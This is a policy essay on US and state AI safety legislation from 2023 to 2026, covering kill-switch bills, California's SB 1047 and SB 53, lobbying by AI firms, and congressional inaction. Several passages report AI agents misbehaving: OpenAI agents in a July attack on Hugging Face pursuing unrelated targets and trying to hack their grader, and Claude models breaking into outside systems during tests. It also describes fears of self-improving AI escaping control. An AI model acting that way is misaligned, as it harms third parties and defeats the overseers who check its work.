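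The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is awkward because OpenAI's agents began in a test. Researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and punishing them for finding it would discourage that work, so the exception makes sense. An attack on an outside company should not count as part of a controlled test, but it would help if the sponsors wrote that into the bill.

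### Kennedy's request for unanimous consent

In the Senate, Kennedy tried to pass a much simpler kill-switch bill. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, and the company would control the switch. Lieu and Moran also wanted the government to be able to order a shutdown.

Kennedy had predicted "baby steps" in September 2023, and three years later he was offering a small bill of his own. Before he took it to the floor, he told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and was unlikely in the weeks after them. He was unsure whether anyone would object to his bill.

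On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. He warned that a model able to improve itself repeatedly might, in the worst case, escape effective human control. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill.

The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026) reports that Paul thought an open-ended rule could apply to search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could cause more delay.

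Paul objected to scope, and a threshold like Lieu and Moran's would meet most of that objection because few medical tools cost $100 million in computing to develop. His preference to understand the technology first is harder to satisfy, although Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would have supplied much of the information he wanted. A separate weakness of a company-controlled switch is that it helps when a developer wants to stop a model and lacks the means, but not when the developer prefers to keep a profitable model running.

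Kennedy's fear of self-improving AI was close to what Amodei and Altman had described, but he did not attribute it to either of them in his reported floor remarks. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the episode the latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation. The day before the episode, Stanciuc, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported that senators did not expect progress on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's safety bill or a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, to ban superintelligence.

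### Proposals still under negotiation

Eight days after Paul's objection, Coons and Schatz joined two Republicans, Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma, on a narrower transparency measure. According to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. Disclosure would supply some of the information that Ohm said companies had no duty to provide, but it alone would not stop a company from releasing a model whose dangers it had honestly described.

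Cantwell issued a framework in October. Like Blumenthal and Hawley's in 2023, it was only an outline.

The Senate Commerce draft had more powerful backers. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were leading the talks. Under the draft, developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. Roll Call had reported in March that a discussion draft from Blackburn, nearly 300 pages long, also proposed a duty of care for AI developers.

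Cruz took part in these talks even though he had dismissed the existential dangers as theoretical in 2024. He now said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. This matched another of the executives' warnings, since Amodei had warned senators about biological attacks in 2023. But Cruz was still describing people misusing a model, not a model acting by itself.

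On 10 September, Gold wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. By 14 September, the Commerce negotiators had still not published any text. Cruz had cancelled a committee session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September, he said the committee might still hold one.

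The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. The power to block a release would have little effect if the government had to rely on the developer's own results. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models, a much stronger position than the self-certification in the bill she and Thune had written in 2023.

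## Whether the companies backed the rules once they were written

In 2023 Blumenthal had no legal text to show the executives, so he could not tell whether they would dislike every actual rule. Lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York have since written rules, and the companies have had to take positions on them.

A company's opposition to a bill is weak evidence that its warnings were insincere, because many bills deserve opposition. Better evidence is whether it named the clauses it disliked, whether it changed its position when lawmakers changed them, and whether the alternative it preferred would have imposed any requirements on the company.

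### Three state measures

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote SB 1047, which contained much of what Altman had asked Congress for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described such models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That scope matched Altman's wish to license only future systems.

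Before training such a model, a developer would have needed good cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but it did not require a licence. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents, including any "escape of the model weights", which is very close to Altman's 2023 example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers.

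Both chambers passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule based on size would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, which was IBM's argument. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

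In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill about disclosure. The state Senate voted 37–0 for it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Newsom signed it that September. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

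| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company largely decides the contents, but must publish and follow the plan | Much the same as SB 53 |
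| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No, though the original bill had one |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's. The SB 1047 fine would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

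### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

OpenAI was lobbying European officials before it released ChatGPT. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on documents that Time obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent them a seven-page white paper that September.

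The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties on systems it classes as "high risk". OpenAI wanted its general-purpose models left out of that class. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that chose a high-risk use rather than on those that built the model.

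OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It wanted developers to be able to make urgent safety updates without waiting for officials to assess them, and it asked for exemptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check.

The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said, "They got what they asked for." Other companies also lobbied, so OpenAI's white paper may not have been what persuaded the Parliament.

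The white paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it first appears. OpenAI sent it eight months before Altman testified, and he told senators that the models of the time did not need a new agency. Someone can consistently think that GPT-3 is low-risk and that a far more capable successor should need a licence. The white paper and Altman's testimony are harder to reconcile on who should be responsible. In Brussels, OpenAI wanted the duties to depend on how customers used a model, which is what IBM proposed to the Senate as an alternative to Altman's plan.

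A Commission source told Perrigo that at the first meeting "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the remark. OpenAI told Time that it supported the separate category for "foundation models" in the Parliament's version, which required their developers to carry out risk assessments. In July 2025, OpenAI agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act.

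### OpenAI and SB 1047

SB 1047 was a harder test for OpenAI because it closely resembled Altman's own proposals. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024 and signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understood them. He wanted federal policies instead of "a patchwork of state laws", and warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

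Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to having the state's attorney general and a new state board enforce it. But he proposed no amendments, and amending a California bill could not have made it federal law.

The preference for federal law was older than the bill, as Altman had first taken his proposals to Congress. People with no model to sell also disliked the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained even after legislators had amended it. Newsom, however, rejected the idea that only the federal government could act, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

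As a federal alternative, OpenAI's Kwon pointed to bills in Congress "to regulate frontier AI models" and gave as his example the Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI had recently endorsed. That bill, sponsored by Cantwell and Young, made testing voluntary. OpenAI therefore endorsed a bill that included none of Altman's three requests while opposing one that included versions of two.

Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, made a similar complaint in an open letter that month. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

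### Former insiders before the Senate

Saunders repeated his criticism to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on 17 September 2024, while Newsom was still deciding whether to sign SB 1047. The other witnesses were former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, former Google employee Margaret Mitchell, and former Meta employee David Evan Harris.

Saunders testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor". He also said there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its security controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect against such theft before training began. Harris told the senators that voluntary self-regulation was a myth.

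Toner's testimony partly supports Altman. She said the biggest disconnect between insiders and the public was over artificial general intelligence, which many outsiders saw as hype or a distant fantasy, while people at the leading companies took it seriously and thought it might come soon. If she was right, the executives' warnings reflected what their own staff believed. Her testimony is compatible with Saunders's, because a company can believe its technology is dangerous and still hurry to release it.

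Neither witness was neutral. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left OpenAI's board after he returned, and Saunders had resigned because he no longer trusted the company. But both had seen how OpenAI made decisions, unlike the senators who praised Altman's candour in 2023.

### Altman's change of position

At the Senate Commerce hearing in May 2025, Cruz compared SB 1047 to a "California DMV" for AI models and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although both chambers of the legislature had passed it. He then asked how much a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would harm the country. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." A licence is a form of prior approval, so Altman was condemning the kind of rule he had proposed two years earlier.

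When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". But he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". On standards, he was content for a government body to adopt what the industry had worked out. Companies would then write the tests they had to pass, whereas in 2023 he had wanted outside experts to judge them.

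Competition may explain some of the change. Altman told Cruz that American models were the best in the world but that their lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". Politics probably also mattered. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) describes most of the lawmakers he faced as friendly and deferential. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

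But OpenAI had sent its letter opposing SB 1047 almost nine months earlier, when Joe Biden was president and the White House favoured safety rules, so Trump's return can't explain the letter.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code or agreed to federal testing. OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53. But that October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small advocacy group Encode, which backed the bill, said OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about it. Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had sided with Musk in his lawsuit against the company. That might justify questions about Encode's donors, but it hardly explains why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about SB 53.

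By September 2026, Altman was more comfortable with government review. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process". OpenAI had designated Astra its first model with "critical" hacking abilities. A company can withdraw from a voluntary review, so his praise does not contradict what he told Cruz. But the review does weaken the prediction of disaster, because OpenAI still expected to release a frontier model soon while officials were examining it.

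The evidence suggests that by August 2024 OpenAI no longer wanted the compulsory rules Altman had described to the Senate, though it kept telling lawmakers that it supported regulation. The evidence does not show that Altman invented the danger. It would take internal records to establish whether he wanted those rules in May 2023 and changed his mind, or never wanted them very much.

### Anthropic's conditions

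Anthropic also declined to support SB 1047 at first, but it asked legislators for specific changes. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been hurt. The company feared that officials would "simply be wrong" about which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

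Anthropic wanted developers to publish a safety plan, but said "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under its proposal, officials could punish a company for lying about its plan or failing to follow it, and a developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and the rule that cloud companies must identify large customers, and to allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

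Wiener amended the bill in August in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and much of the pre-harm enforcement, but kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline. On 21 August, the day OpenAI announced its opposition, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a letter signed by Amodei. Amodei judged the new version "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

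That is much less than an endorsement, but Anthropic's position had changed when the text did. Amodei also answered the argument OpenAI made that day, agreeing that federal rules might be best in theory but saying he feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". Congress had still not acted more than two years later.

The July letter also shows Anthropic retreating. In 2023 Amodei had told the Senate that the law should require models to pass rigorous safety tests before release. A year later his company opposed letting a state decide what the tests should be, and preferred to hold developers liable after a catastrophe. That remedy has the weakness Shavell identified, because no company could pay for the worst disasters. Amodei said the science was too immature for detailed rules, which he thought might make sense in two or three years. He had also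 called the science immature in 2023, when he wanted compulsory tests.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law resembles the plan in the company's July 2024 letter: companies publish their own safety plans, the state punishes dishonesty about them, and companies must report most incidents within 15 days. It leaves out the added liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, since it already published a safety policy.

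Anthropic was less supportive of New York's bill. In June 2025, when the RAISE Act still included fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing dangerous models, Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and that its fines could threaten smaller companies. By the time Hochul signed the bill in December, legislators had agreed to cut the largest fine to $3 million and remove the ban. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed this version, while asking for a federal law.

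Sincere objections to particular clauses best explain Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047. But the company still hadn't backed a state measure that could keep one of its models off the market.

### Microsoft, Google, Meta and Musk

Microsoft reversed its position as sharply as OpenAI did, but attracted less attention. In September 2023, Smith told senators that licensing was indispensable for frontier models. In May 2025, he agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz and said the country had to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements" because they would slow innovation. Smith did not say in that answer what had changed his mind about licences. Microsoft's record therefore fits two explanations about equally well, a change of view under competition or a response to a new Senate majority.

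Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern about SB 1047, and ThePrint reports that Meta thought it would make California unfavourable for developing AI. Neither company had asked Congress for a licensing agency. Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred to rely on existing regulators, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025. Their opposition was consistent with what they had said before, so the charge of asking for rules and then fighting them doesn't apply to them.

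Musk supported SB 1047 in August 2024, calling it "a tough call", even though it would have covered xAI if the company trained a large enough model. A year later, he endorsed Sacks's attack on Anthropic, which had just supported a much weaker California law. He had old quarrels with OpenAI and was competing with Anthropic, so his positions are difficult to read as a consistent policy.

### Lobbying and election spending

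Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Both companies reported roughly $3 million for 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. The filings list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so they cannot show whether OpenAI privately worked for or against a safety rule.

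Election spending gives a clearer idea of what the donors want. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes AI laws that vary by state, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target, in November 2025, was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

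Brockman was spending his own money, not OpenAI's. He and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, according to the group's federal filing for the second half of 2025. These donations do not formally represent OpenAI's position, but its president's spending to defeat a safety law's author is relevant to judging how welcome such laws are at the company.

Anthropic funded the other side, announcing a $20 million donation on 12 February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. A donation is better evidence of support than testimony, but the sum was modest. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so $20 million was about half a day's sales. Leading the Future had raised more than six times as much. The New York Times reported that month that Meta had committed $65 million to its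 own groups for state elections.

### The Senate Commerce talks

OpenAI had said since 2024 that it wanted a federal law, and the Senate Commerce negotiations of 2026 gave it a chance to support one. In September, Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies. This counts in its favour, because the draft includes a duty of care and a power to block releases, and goes much further than the voluntary testing bill OpenAI had endorsed two years earlier. But the draft would also override state AI laws, including the California and New York measures, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to like it.

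Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical of the federal talks, fearing that they would let the industry police itself. Anthropic had consistently resisted giving up state rules without a strong federal replacement. In June 2025, Amodei had argued publicly against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and asked for a national transparency standard instead. But in 2024 Anthropic had asked California to let companies decide what went into their safety plans, which was a form of the self-policing it now feared.

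The two companies' disagreement depended on who would run the safety tests, which the negotiators had not settled. If government experts ran them, OpenAI would be supporting something close to Altman's 2023 proposal. If developers tested their own models, OpenAI would have a federal law that displaced stricter state laws and required less than he had proposed. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the talks to be difficult because the senators could not agree how far to go.

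A company's endorsement may also have been losing value. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October, Washington was losing patience with the industry's leaders, who were becoming a political liability.

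## Whether stronger warnings moved Congress: 2023 and 2026 compared

Congress may have failed to act in 2023 because the danger seemed remote, since nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. By September 2026, AI agents had attacked real computer systems, and the heads of rival companies wanted to slow down. If that remoteness was the main obstacle, Congress should have behaved differently in 2026.

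Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

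### What each executive asked for

In June 2026 Altman and Amodei were still asking for nearly opposite things. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman urged lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. Within a week, Amodei was asking for compulsory tests and for the government to have legal power to block dangerous models. Axios judged that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

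OpenAI moved first in September. On the 9th, its chief global affairs officer called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and wanted Congress to pass it before adjourning (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The rules would include common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. OpenAI said it would support state laws until Congress acted. That day it endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to back, citing the recent jump in AI capabilities. In 2024 the company had opposed SB 1047, partly because it disliked a patchwork of state laws.

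OpenAI also endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would not impose the requirement Altman had opposed in June, that developers get approval for an ordinary release, so the endorsement was not a full reversal.

Amodei published his essay three days after Lehane's. He argued for slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control the results. Lehane had written that a fully autonomous version of this was "not happening today", although AI was already accelerating parts of the research.

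Amodei proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and wanted governments to make its competitors do the same.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. He asked Washington for an antitrust waiver to make this possible.
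3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

He did not want companies to stop training models. He also accepted that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

Musk posted only "Dario is right", about an hour after the essay appeared. He had signed the March 2023 public letter asking for a six-month pause, although Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that his post shocked the AI world because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called Amodei's direction "correct" that evening and said the details needed work.

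Altman agreed with Amodei at 12.30 that afternoon and explained his position two days later. He welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). OpenAI had begun writing safety cases, reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs it expected to increase capabilities significantly.

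Altman's post made a law seem less urgent. It was compatible with Lehane's recent argument that the prospect of AI accelerating its own development required more than voluntary commitments, since a company can start early and still want everyone bound by law. But lawmakers who preferred to leave the matter to the industry could now quote Altman. Sacks had already dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government, and said that if they refused, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which at least partly met his challenge.

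None of these September statements asked for the licensing agency that Altman had proposed in 2023, so OpenAI was asking for less on this point even though the warnings had become more urgent. Amodei was asking for more than he had in 2023. He said a pause "made little sense" then because the models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. That is a fair argument against a pause, although he had told the Senate that year that strict testing might cause a substantial slowdown, which might be necessary.

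### What the employees said

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Less than seven weeks later, Amodei had decided a slowdown was needed.

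Solender reported that several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly in the second week of September about existential risks from their companies' products. Pachocki had recently written that the rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution". Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that one Anthropic employee resigned over safety days before Amodei's essay.

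Regulatory capture doesn't explain resignations well, because an employee who leaves gives up a salary and gains little from a rule that burdens the company's competitors, though former staff may still own shares. The employees who resigned had also seen unreleased models and internal tests, which almost no one in Congress had. Their statements are stronger evidence of worry inside the companies than of the benefits of any particular bill.

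### The response in Washington

Hawley and Blumenthal's letter demanding a vote on their evaluation bill was among the first responses. They wrote that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer". The bill was almost a year old, so they did not need Amodei to persuade them. In the passages that Solender quotes, they based their case on attacks by AI agents rather than the executives' change of position.

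In the House, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, partly to start work on a federal framework. A caucus is an informal group and cannot send a bill to the floor. This one would also represent companies that might have to comply with the framework.

Lieu, who was still promoting his kill switch bill, privately urged Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI in 2027 if they won back the House. Sanders was pushing for far stricter measures. He wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which neither Amodei nor Altman supported.

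Legislators begged Johnson to keep the House in session. He refused, and the House left without passing an AI safety bill, beginning a six-week recess due to last until after Election Day. In the Senate, Paul had blocked Kennedy's kill switch proposal on 16 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

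Trump invited the executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September. The guests included Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). When asked why anyone should trust them to, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

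The guests disagreed about the danger. Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. The joint commitment that Trump and the executives signed likewise made every company responsible for developing its technology safely. In it, the signatories listed specific steps and said it might eventually make sense to turn them into laws or regulations. Johnson, who was also at the lunch, praised the industry's principles and promised further deliberation but not a bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

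Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a much stronger measure by unanimous consent. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

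This was close to the first two requests Altman had made in 2023, for an agency and for binding safety standards. Cruz objected. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, wanted a role for "independent judges", and said federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also warned against legislating hastily. More than three years had passed since Altman's first hearing, but the warning was fairer when applied to Warner's bill, which did not yet have a number. Asking every senator to accept it without amendment was probably more a public challenge than a serious attempt to pass it.

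Amodei did get some of what he wanted from the White House. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators, and he praised the administration for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents. These correspond roughly to parts of his first and third steps. But the accord is voluntary, and countries can have many reasons for setting up a hotline, so it would be wrong to credit his essay with either.

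### The two years side by side

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned | Altman, Amodei, and professors including Bengio and Russell | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis, and current and former employees |
| Main dangers | Biological attacks within two or three years, and loss of control at no stated date | Swarms of agents that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and AI that speeds up its own development |
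| Evidence | Anthropic's study of partial help with biological weapons, and forecasts | The attack on Hugging Face, and lesser incidents at other companies |
| Main requests | Altman: licences, tests and audits. Amodei: compulsory tests, secure supply chains and research money | OpenAI: compulsory national safety rules. Amodei: evaluators, an antitrust waiver and international coordination |
| Control of Congress | Democrats held the Senate and Republicans the House | Republicans held both chambers |
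| President | Biden | Trump |
| Lawmakers' reply | Praise for the executives' candour, and support for an agency from several senators | Demands for a vote, several competing bills, and a Speaker who preferred self-regulation |
| Bills and outlines | A Section 230 bill, the licensing framework, and Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Bills on audits, kill switches, liability and a safety board, besides the evaluation bill from 2025 |
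| Closest approach to passage in the Senate | Hawley's request for unanimous consent, which Cruz blocked | Kennedy's request, which Paul blocked, and Warner's, which Cruz blocked |
| White House response | Voluntary commitments, then an order requiring developers to report large training runs | A voluntary accord |

The executives' wording was not much stronger in 2026 than in 2023. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026, however, the executives gave a much earlier date, and people could examine an actual attack.

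Trump's response to the September 2026 warnings was weaker than Biden's in 2023. Biden's order required developers to report to the government, while that month's accord was voluntary. The Trump administration had used compulsory measures against Anthropic in June, but that was before the executives' joint appeal.

In 2026, Congress did not pass a safety law within twelve weeks, despite real incidents and warnings from rival executives. This result is limited to that short period, under unified Republican government and with an election approaching. Congress hadn't passed a safety law twelve weeks after Altman's May 2023 testimony either, and the licensing framework was still a month away. Congress was further along at the same point in 2026, because members already had detailed bills to debate. But several of those bills predated the September warnings, so the warnings cannot have produced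 them.

Cruz's part in the Senate Commerce talks was already a change from his 2024 position, and when he blocked Warner's bill, he said he shared concerns about the safety warnings. A count of laws passed would miss this change, though negotiations don't legally bind anyone.

Too much else changed between 2023 and 2026 to isolate the effect of the warnings. The House was Republican both times, but Republicans had since won the Senate and the presidency. Altman first testified almost 18 months before a national election, while Amodei published his essay 52 days before one. An approaching election can make politicians eager to act on a popular subject, but it also takes them home to campaign. The companies had also become much larger. Their wealth gives them more influence over Congress but also gives Congress more reason to watch them, so the net effect of their growth is unclear. The attacks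 and the warnings came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to know how lawmakers would have reacted to either alone.

The danger may still have seemed remote to many members. Amodei acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Solender observed that Congress tends to cooperate across party lines after crises. One of his examples was the 2022 gun safety law, which passed a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. AI had not caused any disaster as visible as that. Even Schatz, a supporter of compulsory rules and co-sponsor of Warner's bill, said the Senate should wait until the lame-duck session after the election to take up AI, unless a "catastrophic event" required it to return sooner.

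Americans were already worried about AI in 2023. In Pew Research Center surveys, 52% of American adults said in August 2023 that they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 50% said so in June 2025. A 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. The 2026 poll that Lieu and Moran cited for their kill switch does not show that support for regulation had grown, because it asked a different and easier question. Almost anyone who doesn't have to pay for a shutdown switch is likely to think it prudent. The earlier polls make it unlikely that Congress failed to act in 2023 because voters were content.

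### Democrats after the midterms

Two days before the midterms of 3 November 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that they expected Washington to be harsher on AI companies after the election, and described OpenAI's plans for a new policy push. Democrats won, and a month later the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on the party's new ambitions for AI.

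Most senators of either party would accept the goal of preventing the worst harms, but Democrats' existing proposals would pursue it in very different ways. Warner would let companies build frontier models but require them to meet government standards. Trahan's draft would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. Sanders would ban the most advanced systems that Warner wants to test. A party can combine standards with liability fairly easily, but it would have to choose between a safety board and a ban.

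The midterm victory makes Lieu's select committee a realistic possibility. It could hold hearings on subjects that the House now divides among several committees, and the FRONTIER Act alone went to two. But select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor unless the House gives them that power. Without it, Lieu's committee might investigate the July attack and still have to hand its proposals to the existing committees.

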